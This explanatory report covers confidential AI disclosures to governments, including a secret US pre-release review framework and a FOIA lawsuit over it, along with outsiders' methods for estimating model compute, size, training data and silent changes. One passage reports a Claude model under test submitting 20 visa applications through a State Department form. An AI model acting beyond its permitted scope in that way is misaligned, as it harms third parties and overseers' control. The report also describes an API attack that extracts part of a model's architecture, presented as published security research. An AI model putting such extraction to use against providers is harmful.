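Britain's institute belongs to a government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act covers it. It can withhold what a company told it in confidence, as well as information whose release would harm commercial interests or national security. On the last two grounds, it must weigh the public interest in releasing the information. The American exemption for confidential business information has no such test.

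The EU AI Office probably receives the most systematic records, since companies that signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter send it a report on each model's systemic risks. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in the information they receive. Anyone can ask the European Commission for a document, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester has to argue for that public interest without having seen the document.

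California is the most closed of the five. SB 53 exempts developers' filings with Cal OES from the state's Public Records Act, though the office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The office's yearly report on incidents should at least show whether any company has reported a critical safety incident. It will not cover the summaries of risks from internal use, so the public may never learn what those summaries contain.

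### The secret American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together.

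The order does not mention CAISI and gives the standards agency that houses it only a consulting role, so the main decisions moved from a body that had published test results to an intelligence agency. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The framework might also cover biological weapons or loss of control, but the order does not require this.

The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the 30-day window replaced a planned 90-day one, and taking part may still be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Events after the order also gave other developers good reason to take a government invitation seriously. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the export-control directive that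 led the company to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit new models to government-approved partners.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials acknowledged that the framework itself was not classified, but one told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The White House discussed the framework with selected companies on 4 August.

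Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people briefed on those meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects the press reports. The framework reportedly exempts open models and covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it does not clearly define "advanced capabilities" or what would count as a threat. Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model. During the review, the company would hold the model in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its own employees' use.

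If the reports are right, the framework restricts how a company uses an unreleased model internally, which SB 53 does not. The public can't tell whether any company has followed this restriction.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August to ask four federal agencies for the framework. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four agencies produced anything, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

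The White House science office then released 132 almost entirely redacted pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had joined the discussions. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It supplied an index that describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

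| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; cybersecurity information law; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; cybersecurity information law; confidential business information |

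The earliest message about trusted partners in the index predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were deciding who could use new models before they had finished the rules. The government pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority behind both programmes. It may have no separate legal analysis, or none that fell within the narrowed request. The index lists no terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE.

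The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. The exemption covers only properly classified information, and the government now argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The seven pages may quote the classified thresholds, or officials may have classified the document later, which the rules allow in some circumstances. But an agency must normally release whatever it can separate from the secret parts, and this one says it can release nothing. The executive order already publicly describes the 30-day window and the trusted partners. If the framework repeats any of this, the agency could probably release part of the framework safely. A judge can read the pages in private and decide whether any of the text can be released.

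The cybersecurity claim rests on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats and defences with the government. A list of customers approved to use a model may not count as that kind of information. The law expires in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). If it lapses, the existing records would probably stay closed, because the law would still protect information shared before it expired. But companies could become more reluctant to share new information.

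The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Shortly before that, the group's lead counsel had told Marcus she expected an agreement on a schedule for producing records. A schedule would require the government to respond by a certain date, but not to release records that the law exempts.

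Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and the framework does not appear to have become public since. Congress could replace the framework. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require NSA review and penalise companies that refuse, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill would settle the question of legal authority, but an NSA review could be just as secret.

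### Reporting incidents to Washington

The White House has also opened a private channel for reporting incidents. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation but did not specify a penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

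The announcement followed a report from Anthropic to the State Department. A Claude model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and a State Department official said no agency systems were compromised. Anthropic published its own report the next day. It confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems, so the public learned about the visa applications from an official.

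### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested major models before release. Semafor reported that Anthropic refused to submit its latest model in early September, raising fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

Two weeks later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed the request when the article came out. The dispute was over early and special access, since the models were already public and the institute could presumably have used the released versions like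 any other customer.

A senior US official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, Anthropic's earlier refusal may also have followed a request from Washington, but the reports do not establish that. The White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

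There is some sense in this, because a model that finds software flaws quickly gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and each extra holder is another place it could leak from. But Britain must defend its own systems against the same model once it is public. Delaying the institute's access also removes a second opinion while it could still affect the release.

By 11 October the administration had reversed itself, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House did not immediately comment, so most of this episode is known only from unnamed sources. Neither company has given a full public account of which models it withheld.

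### The case for confidentiality

In 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their public release, then published their findings. These tests are a good example of what a confidential channel can achieve. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had good reason to share less if the institutes had been obliged to publish everything they received.

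Governments also know things that private testers don't. The NSA can compare a model's hacking skills with classified knowledge of real attacks. Other agencies can use the 30 days to fix flaws the model finds in hospitals' or banks' software. Announcing those flaws publicly would help attackers before it helped defenders. Confidentiality also protects trade secrets.

These advantages depend on whether the recipients can judge what they receive. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency was not part of the task force's project. California's summaries go to an emergency services office that has published no assessment of them. The task force and the office may have capable staff, but outsiders have no way to tell. Confidential filings can also create a security risk. According to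 Faegre Drinker, critics of the software-flaw clearinghouse warn that a single platform holding so many disclosures could become a target.

### The costs of secrecy

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its AI framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued in their letter that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have seen the rules, over smaller ones that haven't. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings.

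The argument is strongest for a small company building a closed model, because it may not know what the government will expect of it or how long a release could be delayed. The argument is weaker for open-source developers, because the framework reportedly exempts their models. But they could still be at a disadvantage if they can't become trusted partners. A software company with early access to a new model can find and fix flaws in its software before anyone else can exploit them, and Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become partners.

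Secrecy can also hide the government's mistakes. If a model causes serious harm after officials clear it, the public won't know whether the officials tested for that danger, missed it, or saw it and did nothing. Protect Democracy notes that researchers studying the Hugging Face attack can't find out whether the federal review looks for similar behaviour. They may be duplicating the review's tests or leaving a gap they wrongly assume it covers.

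The public may also be unable to tell a security decision from a political one. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how it could use their technology. Protect Democracy is suing the government, so its account is one-sided, and nothing in the index shows that officials chose partners improperly. But the government could answer the accusation more convincingly if it published the criteria.

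Confidential disclosure to governments can make it harder for the public to hold both companies and officials accountable. A developer can tell customers that the government reviewed its model, and the government can tell voters that it is supervising the developer, but the public can't examine the basis for either claim.

### Middle routes

Protect Democracy wants the procedure, the terms of participation, the participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. That is a sensible limit on what to redact. Disclosing the exact score that triggers a review could help a developer train a model to stay just below it, but naming the agency that conducts the review would not help anyone build a weapon. It matters that a judge or another independent reader reviews the redactions, because the 132 nearly blank pages show that redaction works poorly when the agency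 that wants secrecy does it.

Public summaries avoid some of these arguments over individual lines. The White House could publish how many models it reviewed, how long each review took, and whether it asked for a delay or new safeguards. California's yearly report on incidents will test this approach. So few companies count as frontier developers that readers may guess which one an anonymous entry describes. If the state removes enough detail to prevent that, the report may be too vague to be useful. The ranges used to report national security requests already have this problem, because a range that starts at zero doesn't show whether there were any.

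Delayed publication works better for test results than for the names of trusted partners. Publishing a weakness before the model's release might help someone attack the company or its early customers, but much of that risk fades once the company has fixed the weakness or released the model. Partners also become less of a target for thieves once everyone can use the model, but a customer list can stay commercially valuable for years.

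The delay before publication has to be short. Anthropic released new generations of Fable and Mythos in June, September and November 2026, so a report published a year after a model's release could describe one that few people still use. The joint report on o1 came out on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release, which left customers time to act on the findings. A rule could set a similar deadline and let officials extend it only if they stated a reason. Readers would then at least know that a report existed and when to expect it.

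## How do outside researchers work out what is not disclosed?

Outside researchers can't see what developers tell governments, but they can work out some of it from published figures and how the models behave. They can estimate a model's size and training compute, test whether it was trained on a particular text, and detect when the company changes the model. These estimates are good when the developer publishes the main inputs, but they can be wrong by a factor of 30 when it publishes almost nothing.

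### Training compute

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total, C, is therefore:

C = 6 × N × D

D is the number of training tokens, and N is the number of parameters active for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network, so N can be far below the total number of parameters.

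The other way starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the group's database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to try both. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

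6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, each of which can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, they would have performed:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The two results match if utilisation was about 35%, which is within the typical range.

Someone who knew only the chip-hours could have assumed 30–50% utilisation and estimated 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the first result. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles about twice as fast. Using that speed with the same utilisation range would have given 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too high. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method requires assuming a utilisation rate.

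Researchers can also use the formulas together to roughly check a developer's figures. If DeepSeek had reported only a quarter of those chip-hours, the implied utilisation would be 139% at the 16-bit speed, which is impossible, and 69% even at the 8-bit speed, which is implausibly high. The check would not detect a small understatement, or one in which the company also under-reported the number of tokens.

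Both calculations cover only pre-training. Later stages added about 5% to V3's chip-hours, but they can add much more for models trained to reason through long reinforcement learning. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI attributes the decrease to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training. It adds that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

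### Compute for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the numbers these formulas need, so Epoch AI looks for substitutes. *Models over 1e25 FLOP* uses Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom, largely because "a few tens of millions" is vague.

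Epoch AI can also estimate a closed model's training compute from its test scores. It takes models with known training compute, fits a curve for each benchmark showing how scores rise with compute, and reads off how much compute would produce the closed model's score. Using many benchmarks averages out some of the noise. The method assumes that the closed model's developer was about as efficient as the others. A developer with a better training method would have needed less compute than the estimate. Epoch AI therefore compared leading models from 2024 only with models that were roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or more so.

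Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to the estimates in its database, each of which stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Published figures, or an assumption only about utilisation |
| Likely | 10 times either way | A further gap, such as an unknown number format |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Plausible ranges for training time and hardware, as for GPT-4 |

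Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, "Speculative". Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, to almost 5 × 10^27. In its reasoning, Epoch AI gives a narrower range, "probably" between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Even that range includes California's threshold of 10^26, so an outsider could not have used it to prove that Opus 4 made Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53.

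### Architecture from output scores

In 2024, researchers showed that some companies were inadvertently revealing part of their models' architecture through their APIs. Before a language model picks its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens.

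These 100,000 scores can't vary freely, because they all come from the much shorter list. If the hidden width were two, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns, so a researcher could build any third set from two different ones. With a width of 4,096, the researcher would need 4,096 different sets. To find the width, the researcher collects scores for thousands of prompts and counts how many sets can't be built from earlier ones. This count is the rank of the matrix of scores. Rounding errors make every set slightly new, so in practice the researcher looks for the point where the new information suddenly drops to almost nothing.

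Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's API returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore recover all the scores by raising other tokens into the visible list. They found a width of 1,024 for OpenAI's Ada model and 2,048 for Babbage, and extracted the whole final matrix of each for under $20. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated that width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

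The width suggests a size only if the rest of the model is ordinary. A standard network has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, and open models of that width often have 32 layers:

12 × 32 × 4,096² = 6.4 billion

A mixture of experts with the same width could have many times more.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Finlayson and colleagues had argued that this was unnecessary, because customers could use the same method to detect when a provider changed a model, which would build trust. They also pointed out that the more effective protections tend to interfere with features customers legitimately use, such as raising a token's score. Customers of closed models now typically receive only text, so the method is mostly of historical interest for frontier models, although it works wherever a provider still returns enough scores.

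### Size from price, speed and knowledge

Researchers also estimate a model's size from its price and speed. To generate a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. Suppose the chips that serve a model can read 20 trillion bytes a second and the model writes 100 tokens a second, one at a time. The chips can then read at most 200 billion bytes per token, so the model has at most 200 billion active parameters if each takes up one byte, or 400 billion if each takes up half a byte. Outsiders usually don't know which chips a company uses, how it stores the parameters or how many customers share a machine. Prices also include an unknown profit margin. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at more than a factor of two.

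Li proposes estimating a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can reason its way to the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't give the year in which a minor museum opened unless it has stored that fact. Earlier research suggests that models store only about two to four bits of knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models of known size on them. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the active number did.

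Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the size at which an open model would get the same score. The 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. A change of five percentage points in the score doubles or halves the estimate, so a model that refuses to answer when it is unsure can look much smaller than it is. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models. Estimates above a trillion parameters are also uncertain because very few open models are that large.

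The method's short history gives reason for caution. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, two critics reran the code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, although the original paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so inflated the estimates for large ones. The critics also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers shared a name. After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

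Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper scores answers differently, drops 89 questions and estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The critics thought the basic idea was sound, but they don't regard their own estimate of 1.5 trillion as reliable either.

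*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers famous texts instead of obscure facts. Almost every developer trains on the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, and larger models remember them better. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 37 famous texts, between 4 and 24 tokens long, and checked whether it could supply the next word. He combined the results into a single index and fitted a curve to 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size.

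The sizes of mixture-of-experts models were harder to estimate, so Nikolić gives only a minimum for them. The minimum was correct for all 16 open models he tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but the method established only that it had at least 111 billion. He treats every closed model as a possible mixture of experts, so readers can infer little about a closed model's true size from its minimum.

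Public statements by Elon Musk and his company xAI offer a rare check on some of these numbers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk told investors Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that in June 2026 xAI said a new model had 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as its production model.

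| Model | Li's estimate (90% interval), trillions | Nikolić's minimum, trillions | Company's figure, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2.1 (0.64–6.6) | – | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 (0.62–6.3) | – | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.69 (0.22–2.2) | – | About 0.5, if it was the production model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 (0.50–5.1) | 0.43 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 (0.33–3.4) | 0.11 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 (0.68–6.9) | 0.11 | None |

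Li's intervals contain all three of xAI's figures. This is only mildly encouraging, because the top of each interval is ten times the bottom. If Grok 4.20 was the production model, the estimates also seem to reflect that it is much smaller than Grok 4, which is more impressive. The test was not blind, since all three figures were public before Li revised the estimates, but Li did not use these Grok models to fit the curve.

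The methods can also give very different estimates. GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden width suggests about 7 billion parameters if it is an ordinary network, while Nikolić's curve gives 17 billion. The model scored 62.2% on Li's questions, which implies about 250 billion on Li's scale. OpenAI updated the model several times, so the researchers may not have tested the same version, and a mixture-of-experts design could explain part of the gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which estimate is closest.

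Such disagreements arise partly because companies train their models differently. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) confirms that factual recall rises with size across 16 open models, but finds that Llama models consistently recall more facts than their size predicts, while Gemma and Qwen models recall fewer. An outsider can't tell whether a closed model is more like Llama or Qwen. Recall is therefore more useful for telling a 100-billion-parameter model from a 2-trillion-parameter one than for ranking two flagship models by size.

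### Was a text in the training data?

If a model can recite several paragraphs of an obscure book word for word, it almost certainly trained on a copy of them. But this doesn't show where the copy came from, which mattered a great deal in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A failure to recite a text proves very little, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on.

Researchers can try to identify undisclosed training data with membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most versions rely on models often assigning higher probabilities to text they have trained on, as *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) explains. In the simplest version, a researcher measures how predictable the model finds a text and flags the text as likely training data if its predictability passes a threshold.

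*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two reasons why it is difficult to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Developers train on enormous datasets and often show the model each text only once, so a single text may leave hardly any trace. Texts also overlap. A news article that was not in the training data may share most of its phrases with articles that were, which makes it unclear what "not in the training data" should mean.

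Many published tests of whether a model trained on a given text nonetheless seemed to work, probably because of a flaw in how researchers chose their examples. To check a test, they need some texts that the model trained on and some that it didn't. They often took the first group from before the model's cutoff date and the second from after it, so the groups also differed in other ways, such as whether they mentioned recent events. A test can score well by telling old texts from new ones, without detecting whether the model trained on them.

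Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked for this with a classifier that looked only at which words a text contained, without using the model. They found strong differences between the two groups in all six datasets they examined. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion with similarly simple methods and argued that researchers could not trust the existing evaluations.

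A fair test of methods for detecting training data needs two groups of texts that differ only in whether the model trained on them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) builds such groups using OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. It matches the texts for quality, date and vocabulary, then tests 15 detection methods on four models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. A second version leaves out the matching, so a method that does much better on that version is probably relying on other differences between the groups.

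Authors who suspect that a company trained a model on their books can't usually run such a controlled comparison, because they don't have a set of near-identical books that the company certainly didn't use. An author who plans ahead could create a comparison set by writing 1,000 versions of a meaningless sentence, then choosing one at random and publishing it on her website. If a later model assigns that version a higher probability than any of the other 999, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 1,000. But one sentence may affect the model too little to detect, and the author needs the model's probabilities, which closed APIs seldom provide.

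### Detecting silent changes

Customers also need to detect when a provider changes a model without renaming it. The provider might fine-tune the model, replace it with a smaller imitation, change its hidden instructions, or store its parameters less precisely to save money. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test in which the customer assumes nothing has changed and looks for evidence against that assumption. The test has to be cheap as well as accurate because customers need to repeat it often.

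*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes the largest monitoring effort, which checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. The method requests a single token along with the model's probabilities, then checks whether the probabilities have shifted. It costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. The monitoring found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 services from seven providers. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

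All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because their weights are public. This is weak evidence that closed models change less, because the method works only where a provider returns probabilities. Hourly checks on 189 services for four months amount to roughly 540,000 comparisons, so a test that was wrong just 1% of the time would raise more than 5,000 false alarms. Avoiding them requires a very strict threshold for suspecting a change, which means the test will miss small changes.

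When a provider returns only text, customers can look for changes in the model by comparing samples taken at different times. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with a standard statistical test that checks whether two samples are likely to have come from the same model. It suggests that developers share the cost of this testing through community-run observatories.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can also compare a service's answers with those of the original weights. Li cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Outsiders can't run this comparison for Claude or GPT because the weights aren't public. They can notice that a closed model has changed, but they need the company's help to learn what changed. A harmless software update may look much like a switch to a cheaper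 model.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Epoch AI can multiply published numbers without anyone's permission, but researchers who query a closed model need an account and must accept terms of service that often forbid reverse engineering. Nikolić's method takes 123,000 prompts per model, so a company that watches for distillation might easily mistake a researcher using it for a rival and close the account. The company might also secretly alter the answers, as American security agencies recommend for suspected distillers, and the researcher would then unknowingly publish a wrong estimate.

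*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researchers follow established practices for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for such research. Researchers need both commitments because losing access to the model can end a study even if the company has promised not to sue.

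The safe harbour proposal fits some of this research better than the rest. A researcher who checks whether a company has changed a model without announcing it clearly serves the company's customers. But a company could argue that working out a model's parameter count exposes a trade secret and does nothing for safety, so a safe harbour would need to state whether it covers such research.

The condition about reporting flaws can also make it harder to research a model's architecture. In security, a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before criminals use it. When Carlini and colleagues reported theirs, OpenAI and Google restricted the method, which also made it harder for outsiders to check the width of later models. A safe harbour would protect the researchers in such a case, but the company could still restrict the method they had used.

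## Why do developers withhold information, and do their reasons hold?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for omitting the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. Outsiders still have to guess how large GPT-4 is. OpenAI withheld the compute figure even in a chart of performance against compute, which it included to show how accurately it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It set GPT-4's compute to 1 and gave the other models' compute as fractions of that, so readers can see that the prediction was good without learning how much compute OpenAI used.

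OpenAI did disclose that it had accidentally mixed part of a test called BIG-bench into the training data, and it excluded that test from its results. It also planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI gave its two reasons for the whole list of omissions, so readers can't tell whether it thought publishing the hardware, for example, would be dangerous or just unprofitable. Other developers have since given similar reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". xAI sued over California's training data law to protect its trade secrets, and Meta cited legal uncertainty when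 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Wan and colleagues report that Google and Anthropic both cited security as a reason for withholding some answers from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI).

Some of these reasons apply well to certain items and poorly to others. The last column of the table uses the 2025 FMTI for the items that the index covers.

| Item | Best reason to withhold it | Who has published it anyway |
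|---|---|---|
| Detailed training methods | Rivals could copy them | DeepSeek, in part |
| Compute for the final training run | Rivals could infer costs | IBM and Writer |
| Names of licensed data sources | Contracts and copyright suits | IBM |
| Working instructions for a weapon | Misuse | Nobody, rightly |
| How the company protects model weights | Security | Eight of 13 companies |
| Results of risk tests, at release | Liability | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI |
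| Total number of banned accounts | No strong reason | Anthropic |

### Commercial advantage

A company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on experiments to find a better training method, and a rival might copy it from a few pages of description. If companies had to publish such methods, they would have less reason to look for them. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* defends trade secrets in general on these grounds, but it also compares hidden information to a monopoly and notes that markets usually work better when information is easy to get. Whether secrecy is worthwhile therefore depends on how much a particular disclosure would discourage investment.

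By that standard, companies have a good case for keeping detailed training methods secret but a poor one for hiding the total compute used to train an old model. The public would learn a lot from a rounded figure, and rivals would learn little. Their engineers can probably estimate the total at least as well as Epoch AI can, and some of them may have worked at the company that trained the model.

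METR is better placed than most outsiders to judge developers' reasons for withholding information, because it has read material that Anthropic withheld. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines five passages that Anthropic removed from a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it removed four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found these labels broadly accurate, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. In its assessment of four companies at about the same time, METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where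 noted.

The redactions mattered much more in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic let it state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other scientists might have drawn different conclusions from it.

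The difference probably arises because disclosure on some subjects reveals more about how a company builds its models. A company can usually describe a test of whether its model sabotages code without revealing how it trained the model. But the best evidence of how fast a company is improving its models is likely to include details of the improvements themselves. The commercial reason for withholding information is therefore strongest on one of the questions the public most needs answered.

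A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the withheld information "could accelerate other AI developers". She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

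Byrne's argument is stronger, since a parliamentary committee doesn't train models. The committee could leak the report, but that is a reason to handle it securely. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already proposed that developers give some information to governments but not to competitors. For instance, an incident report would describe the dangerous use the company had seen but leave out the model's architecture, compute and data.

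Secrecy also slows the spread of good safety practices. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that rival developers learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies tell her they study other companies' system cards and risk reports, but these seldom give enough detail for others to repeat what worked. Cotra works for METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, so she has an interest in evaluators being free to publish but is also well placed to know what companies read.

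### Misuse and security

Nobody can take back dangerous instructions once they are public, which is a very good reason to withhold a model's detailed answers about making a virus or a working method for removing its safeguards. That reason does not apply to the number of banned accounts, a year's electricity use or the fact that a test took place.

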